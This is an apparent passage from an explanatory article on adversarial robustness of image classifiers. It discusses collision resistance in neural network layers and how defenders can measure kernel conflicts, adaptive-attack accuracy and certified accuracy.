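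*Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* proves a stronger result for a similar activation, which switches between +1 and −1 at random thresholds. Under suitable conditions, every online algorithm has an exponentially small chance of finding two very different inputs that collide. An online algorithm fixes the inputs one at a time and sees only the part of the matrix for the inputs it has fixed so far. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of algorithm.

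The same work shows why common activation functions are poor candidates. For activations that become constant above some level, its efficient algorithm finds two different inputs whose weighted sums all exceed that level, so both inputs give the same output. ReLU is constant below zero instead, so reversing the signs of the two inputs makes all their outputs zero.

Trained image networks differ from these models in almost every relevant respect. Their weights aren't random, and they have many layers. Their activation functions change gradually, because training needs useful gradients and a function that jumps between +1 and −1 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Their inputs have many possible values instead of two. Even if the limited number of colour levels makes exact collisions between stored pictures hard to find, an approximate collision from the kernel is enough to make a network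 misclassify a picture.

Collision resistance also conflicts with the purpose of a robust classifier. A good hash function gives unrelated codes to nearly identical messages, whereas a robust classifier should give nearly identical pictures the same label. An activation function that oscillates rapidly makes collisions harder to find because small changes can reverse its output, but this sensitivity also makes a classifier easy to attack. Even when collisions are hard to find, they still force errors.

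### What a defender should measure

A defender can check a linear first layer directly for harmful collisions by calculating the smallest ℓ2 budget at which each pair of pictures from different classes conflicts. This budget is half the length of the pair's difference after its kernel component is removed. If all the results are well above the attacker's budget, the layer's kernel does no harm to the pictures tested, however many dimensions it has. The check needs only the layer's weights and a labelled dataset, which should include both training and test pictures. Deeper layers require the search that Bhagoji and colleagues introduced with their conflict graph, but this search is still too slow for large networks.

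Conflicts account for only some of the possible errors, so the defender also needs to measure robust accuracy under an adaptive attack. An adaptive attack includes every step of the defence in its calculations, such as shrinking the image, setting features to their average or rejecting inputs with an unusual kernel component. If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker should replace it with a smooth approximation, as researchers did to lower MeanSparse's score.

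An attack can find a network's failures but may miss some, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower limit if the certificate allows for rounding. For the same network, norm and budget, the true value lies between the two. Both figures count the original label as correct, so people should also check a sample of the altered pictures to make sure the budget is too small to change what the pictures show.
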